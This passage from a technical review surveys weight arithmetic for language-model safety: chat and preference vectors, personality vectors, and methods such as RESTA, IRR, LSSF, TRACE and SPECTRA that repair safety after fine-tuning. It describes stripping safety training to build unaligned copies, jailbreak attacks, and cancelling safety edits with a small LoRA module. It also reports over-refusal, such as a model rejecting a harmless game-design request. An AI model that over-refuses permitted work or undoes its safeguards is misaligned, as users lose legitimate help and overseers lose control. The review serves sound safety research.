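| Pre-trained, λ = 0.5 | 99.9% | 4.61 | 16.2% |
| Fine-tuned, no chat vector | 100% | 7.58 | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 1 | 48.1% | 7.86 | 0.6% |
| Fine-tuned, λ = 0.5 | 100% | 8.02 with a system prompt, 7.89 without | 0.4% |

The half-strength vector worked well on the fine-tuned model, which already followed instructions in Chinese. It was too weak to teach instruction-following or refusal to the model that had only been pre-trained. No single value of λ suits every recipient, and Huang and colleagues leave choosing it to further research.

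English answers also make the safety results harder to interpret. An English refusal counts as safe, but it is a poor answer for someone who reads only Chinese. In the first experiment, the Traditional Chinese model without fine-tuning answered 62.6% of safety prompts in Chinese after the addition. The fine-tuned model answered all of them in Chinese, so its drop in unsafe answers from 21.4% to 3.4% is better evidence that the addition transferred refusal itself.

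### Vectors from two opposite models

A chat vector combines refusals, helpfulness, tone and apparently a preference for English, so λ strengthens or weakens all of them together. One way to isolate a trait is to train two models in opposite directions and subtract one from the other. Suppose that their task vectors are c + t and c − t, where t is the change that produces the trait and c is what both training runs taught, such as the format of the examples. Subtracting gives

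(c + t) − (c − t) = 2t

and the common part cancels.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use this construction for writing style in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*. They train models on contrasting styles and add the difference between their weights to a base model. They claim that users can adjust a style's strength, apply it to other tasks and combine several styles. Style is a relatively easy target because it is visible in almost any sentence, whereas harmlessness depends on how the model responds to particular requests.

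Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, apply the idea to helpfulness and harmlessness. Their training data contains pairs of answers with separate labels for which is more helpful and which is more harmless. They first fine-tuned a model to follow instructions, then used DPO to train four versions of it. One learned to prefer the more helpful answers, and another learned from the same pairs with the labels swapped. The remaining two did the same for harmlessness. The vectors and the final model are:

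helpfulness vector = θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful

harmlessness vector = θ_harmless − θ_harmful

θ_new = θ_start + λ₁ × helpfulness vector + λ₂ × harmlessness vector

This experiment adds the vectors back to the model that all four versions started from, so it tests whether traits combine but not whether they transfer to a related model.

The task vectors for each pair of versions were only partly opposite, with cosine similarities between −0.47 and −0.71. If they had been exactly opposite, the second version would have been unnecessary. Liang and colleagues also tried adding only the vectors for the desired behaviour. On Llama-3.1-8B, this gave a harmlessness score of 1.27 from an automatic scoring model, compared with 3.25 for the full method.

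Part of that gain could come from the full method making a larger edit. At these similarities, subtracting one vector from another of equal length gives a vector 1.7 to 1.85 times as long. A fair comparison would scale the single vectors up to that length.

### Adjusting strength and measuring over-refusal

Liang and colleagues set both coefficients to 1 and compared the resulting model with models trained for helpfulness and harmlessness in four other ways. Reward Soup trains a separate model for each goal with reinforcement learning and averages their weights. Safe-RLHF trains one model to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. BFPO and a simple baseline, DPO-safe-first, merge the two sets of labels into one ranking before training. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10.

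| Llama-3.1-8B | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Refusal score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 5.81 | 8.60 | 0.189 | 31 hours |
| Safe-RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 0.212 | 19 hours |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 0.065 | 1 hour |
| DPO-safe-first | 5.60 | 6.53 | 0.067 | 1 hour |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 0.101 | 4 hours |

The refusal score measures over-refusal, which means declining harmless questions. Liang and colleagues asked each model 817 factual questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (complete refusal). Preference vectors caused less over-refusal than the two reinforcement-learning methods but more than BFPO and DPO-safe-first, which scored much lower on harmlessness. Volunteers who ranked answers without knowing which model wrote them also put preference vectors first for helpfulness,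 but behind Reward Soup and Safe-RLHF for harmlessness.

TruthfulQA is a lenient test of over-refusal because its questions rarely sound dangerous. In a harder example from the paper, the models were asked how to design escape routes for a video game about robbing a shop. The model with both vectors replied that no game may involve cruel behaviour, even simulated, while the starting model gave ideas for the game.

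The training method also made a large difference. When Liang and colleagues built the vectors with reinforcement learning instead of DPO, the refusal score for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.101 to 0.698, and harmlessness also rose.

To test whether they could control the strength of each trait, they varied its coefficient from −1 to 1. Helpfulness and harmlessness changed smoothly in the intended directions, and negative values reversed the effects. When they raised both coefficients together, the scores peaked near λ = 1. The scoring models were trained on the same dataset that produced the vectors, so these results show control over helpfulness and harmlessness in that dataset's sense. The scores from GPT-4o and the volunteers are more independent.

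The two traits conflicted less than one might expect. Their vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.34 to 0.40, so each pushed the model slightly in the other's direction. Adding more traits caused more conflict. On Llama-3.2-3B, adding a third vector, for supportive counselling, raised the counselling score from −1.92 to 6.49 but lowered the honesty score from −1.17 to −1.86, below the unedited model's. Adding a fourth vector, for honesty, brought all four scores above the unedited model's, although helpfulness and harmlessness were lower than with their two vectors alone.

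### Personality traits

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, tried to add personality with the same arithmetic. They used the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For each trait, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 dialogues showing a high level of the trait and another on 10,000 showing a low level. They then subtracted the original weights from those of each fine-tuned copy, which gave ten vectors.

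They measured the traits with the Big Five Inventory, a 44-item questionnaire. The model gave open-ended answers, as in an interview, and GPT-4o scored them from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.92 with those of ten human raters.

Trait scores rose or fell smoothly as λ increased. Sun and colleagues tested each vector at 20 values of λ between 0.1 and 2.0 and found correlations above 0.9. Agreeableness scores ranged from 1.1 to 4.9, while a method that adjusts individual neurons moved them only between 3.0 and 4.2. The effect kept growing beyond λ = 1, the strength of the fine-tuned model itself. With the low-agreeableness vector at λ = 1, the model wrote that it cared only about people who could help it reach its goals. At λ = 2, it threatened to "discard you like the trash you are". Scores on a general test of instruction following stayed stable across this range.

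Subtraction worked less well. Subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the trait, as expected. Sun and colleagues also claim that subtracting a low-trait vector raised it, but their scores contradict this.

| Questionnaire score | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| High-trait vector added | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
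| Low-trait vector added | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| High-trait vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low-trait vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

Subtracting a low-trait vector left every trait below its original level, probably because of c, the part all ten vectors share. The vectors came from training on similar dialogues, and Sun and colleagues found cosine similarities above 0.3 among them. Subtracting c − t from the original model adds the trait t but also removes c, which seems to include the ability to talk like a person. After subtraction, the models often replied that they were AIs and had no feelings, which lowers their scores. Taking the difference between the high and low vectors for each trait, as Liang and colleagues do for their preferences, would cancel c.

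The overlap may also make the traits harder to combine. Sun and colleagues added five vectors at once, one per trait, in all 32 combinations of high and low. The average correlation between λ and the questionnaire scores dropped to 0.58, or to 0.65 when they thinned the vectors with DARE. They kept λ at or below 0.4 for each vector because instruction following got worse when the five coefficients added up to more than 2, and this narrower range may explain some of the drop.

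Sun and colleagues successfully transferred personality vectors to role-playing, Korean, Chinese and image-reading versions of Llama-3.1-8B. A model trained to imitate Beethoven scored 2.4 on extraversion, and the high-extraversion vector raised this to 3.9. In the Korean model, the same vector raised extraversion from 3.15 to 4.44, although the training dialogues were in English. The low-extraversion vector lowered the Korean model's score only slightly, to 3.00. In these tests, they added the personality vector at λ = 1.4 and reduced the weight of the recipient's own task vector to 0.6, so the recipients also lost part of their earlier training.

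### Questionnaire answers and behaviour

A personality questionnaire records how a model describes itself, and Sun and colleagues also told the model to imagine that it was a real person. A high score for conscientiousness therefore shows that the model can describe itself as careful, but not that it checks its own code or keeps to a plan through a long task.

As a second measure, they asked each model to describe itself in 300 words and counted the words that earlier research had linked to each trait. The counts reflect how the model writes as well as what it claims, but they still rely on self-description. For single vectors, the counts changed with λ in much the same way as the questionnaire scores.

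When they combined five traits, vectors thinned with DARE had an average correlation of 0.65 on the questionnaire and 0.30 on word use. A prompt listing adjectives for the desired personality reached 0.83 on the questionnaire but only 0.29 on word use, and a longer prompt written by ChatGPT reached 0.89 and 0.19. A method can thus strongly control questionnaire answers with little effect on the writing, though word counts are a crude measure and some of the gap may be noise.

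The image experiment comes a little closer to measuring behaviour. Sun and colleagues showed image-reading models photographs that people strong in a particular trait had liked on Flickr, and asked how each scene made them feel. Human judges found that models with the matching trait responded more favourably. But the models were still only stating feelings, and no choice or action depended on them.

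They also compared the models' internal activations. On questionnaire items, the personality models differed most from the original in the later layers. On maths problems, they found no significant difference, which they interpret as a sign that the vectors leave reasoning intact. It could equally mean that the trait has little influence when the model isn't talking about people or feelings.

Evidence about safety training is more direct, because the tests by Huang and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues measure whether a model complies with a harmful request, not whether it calls itself harmless. These tests are still limited, since the prompts come from a fixed list. Huang and colleagues also used only the seven ordinary categories of the Chinese safety benchmark, leaving out six categories of prompts designed to trick a model into unsafe answers.

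### Effects on different demographic groups

An edit can leave a model's average performance unchanged while moving its errors from one group of people to another. *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues, 2025) tested this on yes-or-no classifiers, not chat models. In the main experiment, Llama-2-7B decided whether short social media posts were hate speech, and the posts were labelled with the gender or race of the people they mentioned.

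They used two measures of unfairness. Demographic parity difference is the gap between groups in how often the classifier flags a post. Equalised odds difference is the gap between groups in its error rates, both for missing hate speech and for flagging harmless posts. Lower is better for both measures.

They fine-tuned a separate model on the posts about each group, added all the task vectors to the original model with a single λ, and compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning on all the posts together. Accuracy was similar. Fairness improved for five of the seven gender groups but only three of the eight racial groups. In the gender experiment, accuracy peaked at λ = 0.2, but the gaps between groups were larger there and shrank as λ rose above 0.3.

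In a second experiment, they added one group's vector to the model trained on all the posts. The vectors for men and for Asian people reduced the average gaps, while the vector for Native Americans increased them with almost no change in accuracy. The average gap can also shrink while the gap for one group grows. In one example from the conference slides of Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, adding a vector at λ = 0.2 reduced the average error-rate gap over the seven gender groups from 0.123 to 0.107, but the gap for women grew from 0.129 to 0.162.

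They also derive an upper limit on the gap in how often the classifier flags posts:

gap ≤ 2L × Σ |λ_g − 1| × ‖τ_g‖

Here τ_g is the task vector for group g, ‖τ_g‖ is its length, λ_g is its coefficient, and L limits how fast the classifier's scores can change as its weights change. The bound shrinks to zero as every coefficient approaches 1. But the proof assumes, without establishing, that the model with balanced coefficients treats all groups equally, so it only limits how far an edit can move a fair model away from fairness.

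The same kind of shift could occur in a chat model, for example if a safety vector made the model refuse harmless questions about one religion more often than harmless questions about another. A refusal score averaged over all prompts, such as the one for TruthfulQA, would not show this difference.

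## Experiments that restore safety after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning an aligned chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on the maths problems in GSM8K. The model gave harmful answers to 1.5% of the instructions in the AdversarialQA test before this training and 24.7% afterwards. For a copy trained on programming examples, the figure was 41.1%.

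Repeating the safety training after each fine-tuning run is expensive. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead store the effect of safety training as a vector and add it to the weights of the damaged model, a method they call RESTA ("restoring safety through task arithmetic"). Most later repair methods start from the same vector but use it to change less of the model.

### The algebra of RESTA

Bhardwaj and colleagues treat the damaged model as an ideal fine-tuned model, with the new skill and all of the original safety, that has lost some multiple λ of a safety vector δ_safe:

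θ_damaged = θ_ideal − λδ_safe

RESTA adds γ times the safety vector:

θ_repaired = θ_damaged + γδ_safe = θ_ideal − (λ − γ)δ_safe

The developer chooses the scaling coefficient γ, and λ is the unknown amount of damage. The remaining error is (λ − γ) times the safety vector.

Suppose an ideal fine-tuning run would set a model's two weights to 0.70 and 0.30. The safety vector is (+0.10, −0.05) and the damage λ is 0.6, so the actual run loses 0.6 times the safety vector and produces 0.64 and 0.33.

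| | γ | λ − γ | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| γ below λ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.305 |
| γ equal to λ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| γ above λ | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.74 | 0.28 |

If γ is smaller than λ, some of the damage remains. If it is larger, the model ends up further along the safety vector than the ideal model and may refuse harmless requests or lose some of its new skill.

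Nobody can observe λ, so developers have to find a good γ by testing. The equations also don't show that the repair will work, because one can define θ_ideal as θ_damaged + λδ_safe for any vector and any λ. Experiments have to show that some value of λ gives a model that is both safe and skilled. There may be no such value if fine-tuning damages safety in directions that the vector doesn't contain, or if each layer needs a different λ.

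### The safety vector

The simplest candidate for a safety vector is the weights of Meta's Llama-2 chat model minus those of its pre-trained base model. Huang and colleagues added this chat vector to Chinese models, but it is unsuitable here because it combines safety with helpfulness. Ideally, one would instead subtract a model that follows instructions but never had safety training. Meta released no such version of Llama-2.

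Bhardwaj and colleagues approximated the missing unaligned model by copying the chat model and undoing its safety training with a small amount of further fine-tuning, which left most of its helpfulness intact. The safety vector is the aligned model's weights minus those of the unaligned copy, so adding it amounts to subtracting a task vector for answering harmful questions. They computed one vector for LoRA models and one for fully fine-tuned models, and used each for all five fine-tuning datasets.

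The unaligned copy learned from 100 questions in CATQA, a set of 550 harmful questions in 11 categories that Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote. They also used CATQA as a test and don't report removing those 100 questions from it, so the CATQA scores may overstate how well the method works. Their other three tests, HarmfulQA, AdversarialQA and DangerousQA, are better evidence.

### Results for RESTA

The five fine-tuning datasets contained general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, programming examples, and maths problems. Bhardwaj and colleagues set γ to 0.5 for all of them. They also tried applying DARE, with a drop rate of 30%, to the fine-tuning changes before adding the safety vector. They used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer was harmful, and excluded answers that its content filter blocked it from judging.

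| Harmful answers, average of five models | HarmfulQA | AdversarialQA | DangerousQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 18.2% | 29.7% | 7.8% |
| LoRA, then RESTA | 5.9% | 10.3% | 2.5% |
| LoRA, then RESTA with DARE | 5.4% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 10.6% | 16.5% | 5.7% |
| Full fine-tuning, then RESTA | 1.5% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

Across the three tests, the average share of harmful answers from the LoRA models fell from 18.6% to 5.1% with DARE and to 6.2% without it. For full fine-tuning, Bhardwaj and colleagues report a drop from 9.2% to 1.5%. Four of the six averages behind those two figures, the ones for AdversarialQA and DangerousQA, don't match the scores of the five models. The table uses recalculated averages, which give a drop from 10.9% to 2.0%, almost as large in proportion.

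RESTA restored safety almost completely after full fine-tuning but only partly after LoRA. The programming model trained with LoRA still gave harmful answers to 18.5% of AdversarialQA instructions after plain RESTA. A fixed γ of 0.5 may have been too small for the more heavily damaged models.

RESTA reduced task performance only slightly. Bhardwaj and colleagues report an average relative loss of 2.4% for LoRA, or 0.8 percentage points, and 0.5% for full fine-tuning. The largest relative drop was on the programming test HumanEval, from 15.9% to 14.6%, or two of its 164 problems. The average LoRA loss is for RESTA without DARE. Adding DARE, which was necessary to reach the 5.1% harmfulness score, raised that loss to 1.1 percentage points.

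The vector also helped in other languages, though less. On a Vietnamese translation of CATQA, fully fine-tuned models gave harmful answers to 45.5% of questions before the repair and 24.1% after it, compared with 10.2% for the original chat model.

Bhardwaj and colleagues varied γ only for the Chinese model. Its task performance stayed close to the unrepaired model's until γ reached 1, and by then its safety on CATQA matched the original chat model's. In later experiments with other models, restoring safety reduced task performance much more.

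### Changing fewer weights

The safety vector changes almost every weight, including many that matter for the new skill. Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) change fewer weights in *Safety Arithmetic* by trimming, as TIES does. They fine-tune a model on harmful answers, keep only the largest entries of the resulting task vector, and subtract these from the model they want to repair. They also steer the repaired model's activations while it runs, moving them towards those it produces for examples of safe answers, so the method doesn't rely on weight edits alone.

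Trimming made a large difference on chat models that had no further fine-tuning. In the AdvBench test, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers to 19.8% of harmful instructions before the edit, 12.9% after the trimmed subtraction, and 6.2% when the steering was added. Subtracting the whole vector instead raised the rate slightly, to 21.7%. For Mistral 7B, the rate was 61.0% before the edit, 39.8% after the trimmed subtraction and 63.1% after the untrimmed one.

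AdversarialQA is a sample of the AdvBench instructions, yet Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the same unedited Llama-2 model gave harmful answers to only 1.5% of them. Differences in prompts and judging can therefore affect scores as much as the repair does, so scores are only comparable within a study.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, don't add the safety vector at all. They use it to decide which fine-tuning changes to undo. Their method, IRR, stands for "identify, remove and recalibrate":

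1. Identify: find the weights where the fine-tuning change and the safety vector have opposite signs. From these, select the weights that matter most for refusal. The importance score is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight would affect that refusal.
2. Remove: reset the selected weights to their values in the aligned model.
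3. Recalibrate: adjust the remaining weights to make up for the loss of skill, using second derivatives of the loss.

Suppose fine-tuning changed three weights by (+0.05, −0.02, +0.03) and the safety vector is (−0.04, −0.03, +0.01). The signs conflict only for the first weight. If that weight is also important for refusal, IRR resets it, leaving changes of (0, −0.02, +0.03) before recalibration. RESTA with γ = 0.5 would adjust all three weights, making the total changes (+0.03, −0.035, +0.035).

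Two unrelated vectors have opposite signs in about half their entries, so the sign rule alone would select far too many weights. Wu and colleagues found that both the sign rule and importance mattered. When they selected weights by importance alone or at random, the model lost much more of its new skill for the same gain in safety. Leaving out the recalibration had a smaller effect.

Researchers fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on maths and on programming, then tested it with harmful questions and with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). They used a classifier to judge whether the answers were safe. Before fine-tuning, the model gave safe answers to nearly all the direct questions and about 83% of the jailbreaks.

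| | Maths model: safe answers, direct / jailbreak | GSM8K | Programming model: safe answers, direct / jailbreak | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 80.1% / 35.3% | 43.1% | 70.0% / 27.4% | 19.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 99.9% / 82.9% | 22.6% | 99.9% / 79.4% | 11.9% |
| RESTA | 99.3% / 77.0% | 41.9% | 98.8% / 78.6% | 14.9% |
| IRR | 99.6% / 79.7% | 42.9% | 99.0% / 81.1% | 19.0% |
| IRR with DARE | 99.7% / 82.1% | 42.6% | 99.3% / 83.5% | 19.0% |

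On direct questions, IRR and RESTA were almost equally safe. IRR's clearest advantage was in programming, where it kept the whole gain from fine-tuning while RESTA lost most of it. After fine-tuning on Chinese instructions, RESTA gave more safe answers to jailbreaks than IRR (88.9% compared with 85.3%) but scored lower on a Chinese knowledge test (33.0% compared with 37.1%).

### Projecting the changes and choosing layers

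Safe LoRA, one of the methods in the table, projects the fine-tuning change in each weight matrix into the space defined by the safety vector and discards the rest. This made the models very safe but also removed the skill they were fine-tuned for. The repaired maths model scored 22.6% on GSM8K, close to the 22.7% that Bhardwaj and colleagues had measured for the chat model before any maths training. On HumanEval, the corresponding scores were 11.9% and 11.6%. The two studies may have run these tests differently, but the close match suggests that the projection deleted nearly everything the models had learned from fine-tuning.

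Safe Delta also uses projection, to suppress the parts of a fine-tuning change that affect safety. *TRACE* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models trained on a mixture of ordinary tasks and harmful examples. With Safe Delta, the models answered at least 98% of harmful requests safely in all six experiments, but the effect on skill was inconsistent. Llama-3.1-8B's maths score fell from 40% to 2%, while Qwen3.5-9B's rose from 59% to 78%. Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen's score may have risen because fine-tuning had weakened its original maths ability and the projection restored some of it.

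These figures for Safe LoRA and Safe Delta come from researchers testing competing methods, so the figures may understate how well either method can work.

SafeMERGE works on whole layers. It merges selected layers of the fine-tuned model with those of a safe model and leaves the others unchanged.

### Adding a low-rank part of the vector

A safety vector can contain changes that harm general abilities. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to resist jailbreaks, and its rate of safe answers on one jailbreak test rose from 81% to 92%. But its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 81.7% to 35.0%, and its score on the reasoning test BBH fell from 68.3% to 20.0%. When they added only a low-rank part of the same weight change to the original model, the jailbreak score was again 92%, while IFEval and BBH stayed close to the original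 model's scores, at 81.9% and 68.5%.

To find this part, they run the aligned model on 128 harmful questions with refusals as answers and record the outputs of each weight matrix. Singular value decomposition gives the strongest directions in these outputs. If the columns of U are the r strongest directions, then P = UUᵀ is the projection onto them, and the repair for each matrix is

W_repaired = W_damaged + αPδ_safe

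where α sets the strength. (The full method also gives the strongest directions extra weight.) ProFS uses the same kind of projection to delete directions linked to toxicity, whereas LSSF uses it to filter what it adds.

Zhou and colleagues choose the number of directions, r, separately for each matrix. They calculate each direction's share, p_i, of the sum of the squared singular values, then add the entropy terms −p_i log p_i, starting with the strongest direction. They stop when the running sum exceeds a chosen fraction η of the total entropy.

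Suppose three directions have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, their entropy terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, totaling 0.80. The strongest direction provides 31% of the entropy and the strongest two provide 71%. With a threshold of η = 0.5, the entropy rule therefore keeps two directions, while applying the threshold to the shares themselves would keep only the strongest.

Zhou and colleagues compared LSSF with RESTA and with Lisa, which limits how far the weights can move during fine-tuning. They trained models with LoRA to sort news articles and Yahoo Answers questions by topic, and with full fine-tuning to answer medical questions. BLEU scores the medical answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with a reference text. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with refusal rates on AdvBench.

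| | News accuracy | Refusals | Yahoo accuracy | Refusals | Medical BLEU | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 86% | 4% | 63% | 4% | 0.44 | 11% |
| RESTA | 69% | 51% | 25% | 33% | 0.18 | 91% |
| Lisa | 80% | 96% | 45% | 89% | 0.21 | 94% |
| LSSF | 85% | 100% | 64% | 100% | 0.42 | 99% |

RESTA did much worse here than in the original experiments, damaging both classifiers without making them safe. The conditions were harsher because the training data apparently included harmful examples, judging by refusal rates as low as 4% and the discussion by Zhou and colleagues. The base model also mattered. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, RESTA nearly matched LSSF on the news task, with the same 92% accuracy and a refusal rate of 99% to LSSF's 100%, but it reduced performance more on the other two tasks.

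The results show that a low-rank part of the vector can restore most of the lost safety, but they don't establish whether a separate safety subspace exists.

### Training a patch for many damaged models

A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can't know in advance how much damage each dataset will do. In the RESTA equation, λ differs between customers, so no single γ suits them all. Li and colleagues showed this with two copies of the same model, one trained on harmful examples and the other trained to summarise dialogues. As they increased the strength of RESTA for both, the first copy's share of safe answers rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the second copy's summary score fell from 50.4% to 6.3%.

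In TRACE, Li and colleagues train a safety vector, which they call a patch, for the specific purpose of being added to damaged models. Training alternates between two phases:

1. Update a copy of the aligned model on a batch of harmful examples and a batch of ordinary tasks, to imitate a customer's fine-tuning.
2. Freeze the copy and adjust the patch so that the two together refuse harmful requests and still perform ordinary tasks.

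The copy becomes more damaged as training proceeds, so the patch has to work at many levels of damage. The patch is a rank-64 LoRA module that the company trains once for each base model and adds at full strength to every customer's model.

The gradual damage was essential. The full method restored safe answers to 100% of harmful requests, compared with 16% for a patch trained only on the undamaged model and 9% for one trained only on the final, most damaged state. The ordinary tasks were also necessary in both phases. When Li and colleagues left them out of either one, the patched model repeated the same tokens and scored 24.7% on MMLU, about the same as guessing.

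The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B after fine-tuning on 100, 500 or 1,000 harmful examples, or on 500 harmful examples mixed with examples of an ordinary task. The table shows the share of Llama's answers that a classifier judged safe on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests not used in training.

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 harmful | 500 harmful | 1,000 harmful | Mixed, summaries | Mixed, database queries | Mixed, maths |
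|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18% | 10% | 11% | 11% | 20% | 12% |
| RESTA | 99% | 15% | 8% | 13% | 21% | 21% |
| Safe LoRA | 18% | 8% | 23% | 83% | 93% | 92% |
| Safe Delta | 18% | 12% | 15% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| TRACE | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

With the TRACE patch, Qwen gave safe answers to at least 94% of requests in every experiment. Task scores for both models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the unpatched versions. The patch also worked after 30 passes through the harmful data, where the lowest safety score was 98.7%. Training took about 21 minutes for each base model, and adding the patch to a customer's model took 0.4 seconds.

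The improvement seems to come from the patch itself. When Li and colleagues replaced RESTA's usual safety vector with it and again varied the strength for the two customers, 97.8% of answers were safe and the summary score was 46.3%.

RESTA was motivated by the milder safety damage that fine-tuning on purely harmless data can cause. Li and colleagues measured only task performance after such fine-tuning, so their experiments don't show how well TRACE repairs that damage. A patch that works after heavy damage should also work after milder damage, but the patch trained only on the final state failed, which is a reason to test this.

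### Strengthening the original refusal direction

In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present SPECTRA, a method that avoids training an unaligned model. It uses the refusal direction r, a direction in the original model's activations. They compute candidates for r by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful prompts, then choose the candidate whose removal best suppresses refusal and whose addition best produces it.

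SPECTRA edits the output matrices of one layer in the fine-tuned model. Chhabra and colleagues first find the matrix's strongest output directions on harmful prompts, as LSSF does, and call the projection onto them Π. The edit to a weight matrix W is

W_new = W + αr rᵀΠW

If the matrix originally turned an input x into the output h = Wx, the new output is

h_new = h + α(rᵀΠh)r

The expression in brackets is a single number that measures how strongly the filtered output already points towards refusal. If it is 8 for a harmful request and 1 for a harmless one, then with α = 0.5 the edit adds 4r to the first output and 0.5r to the second.

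SPECTRA therefore amplifies a refusal signal that has survived fine-tuning and has no effect where that signal is zero. In a medical version of Llama-2-7B-Chat, Chhabra and colleagues found that fine-tuning had weakened the signal at the edited layer by about a quarter. Almost none of this loss came from changes to the weights SPECTRA edits. Earlier layers were passing on a weaker signal, so the edit compensates for damage elsewhere in the network, whereas RESTA and IRR try to reverse the damage.

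The experiments used five publicly available models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-IT for medicine, law or finance. Three automated attacks searched for jailbreak prompts. GCG uses the model's weights to guide the search, while GPTFuzz and TAP rely only on its answers. Another test used harmful questions from each model's field. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of successful attacks, or of harmful questions answered, before and after the edit.

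| | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP | Harmful questions in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medicine | 31 → 6 | 8.8 → 0 | 22 → 0 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama-2, law | 66 → 43 | 15 → 13 | 58 → 0 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama-2, finance | 62 → 47 | 7.8 → 7.8 | 28 → 0 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
| Gemma-2, medicine | 36 → 0 | 68.6 → 7.0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 66 → 1 | 64.7 → 0 | 8 → 10 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

Safety improved greatly for Gemma-2 but unevenly for Llama-2, whose law and finance versions remained vulnerable to the GCG attack. Even before SPECTRA, all three Llama-2 models refused every general harmful request in the AdvBench sample when not under attack, so SPECTRA mainly helped them resist jailbreaks and harmful specialist questions. The largest loss of ability was in the finance version of Gemma-2, whose score on the reading test BoolQ fell from 91% to 86%.

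Chhabra and colleagues tuned the strength and the number of directions separately for each model, which would be harder for a company with many customers. In their main safety results, they compare the edited models only with the unedited ones, so it's unclear from those results whether SPECTRA makes a model safer than RESTA, LSSF or TRACE would.

### Over-refusal, attacks and other harms

Repairs that strengthen refusal may also make a model decline harmless requests. To test this, Chhabra and colleagues gave their models 1,000 ordinary instructions and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to count the refusals. SPECTRA changed the refusal rate by −0.8 to +1.3 percentage points, while SafeMERGE raised it by 11 to 19 points. ActAdd, which adds a refusal direction to the activations for every prompt, raised it by about 89 to 98 points.

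This is an easy test, as TruthfulQA was for preference vectors. A request to explain how a poison affects the body would be a harder test for a medical model. The comparison also reports only refusal rates, and a competing method may have produced more refusals because it was applied at a higher strength.

There is less evidence about over-refusal for the other methods. Hazra and colleagues claim that Safety Arithmetic reduces it. The main tests of RESTA, IRR and LSSF measure skill and how often the model refuses harmful requests, but not how often it refuses harmless ones. Li and colleagues leave ambiguous requests to future work. They trained the TRACE patch to answer every harmful request with the same one-sentence refusal, which teaches it little about how to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

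Wu and colleagues tested with ready-made jailbreak prompts, whereas the attacks on SPECTRA searched for prompts that worked, which is a harder test. Those attacks weren't tailored to SPECTRA's edit, however, and Chhabra and colleagues expect that a sufficiently adaptive attack could get past it. As with ProFS, an attacker who has the weights could also cancel the edit with a small LoRA module, in this case of rank 1.

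TRACE avoids this problem by assuming that customers can use the repaired model but never see its weights or the patch. Li and colleagues do not consider customers who submit many fine-tuning jobs to find one that the patch fails to repair, because they argue this would cost too much.

All these safety tests use direct or disguised requests for harmful content. They don't measure whether a repaired model deceives its users or takes harmful actions when using software tools on a long task. Chhabra and colleagues tested longer conversations, but only for abilities such as remembering earlier instructions. Scores rose for some models and fell for others, and the unedited models scored so low that the test couldn't have revealed much damage.

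## Experiments that merge aligned models with specialist models

A hospital or a bank may want a language model that is good at tasks in its field and also refuses harmful requests. Often it can find a general chat model with safety training and a specialist model that is better at those tasks but refuses fewer harmful requests. If both were fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model, a developer can merge them without further training. In some experiments the merged model was as safe as the chat model, but in others it lost most of that safety.

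### Adding both vectors at full strength

The simplest merge of this kind is MergeAlign. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, compute two task vectors from the pre-trained model θ and add both to it:

domain vector τ_d = θ_specialist − θ

alignment vector τ_a = θ_aligned − θ

θ_merged = θ + τ_d + τ_a

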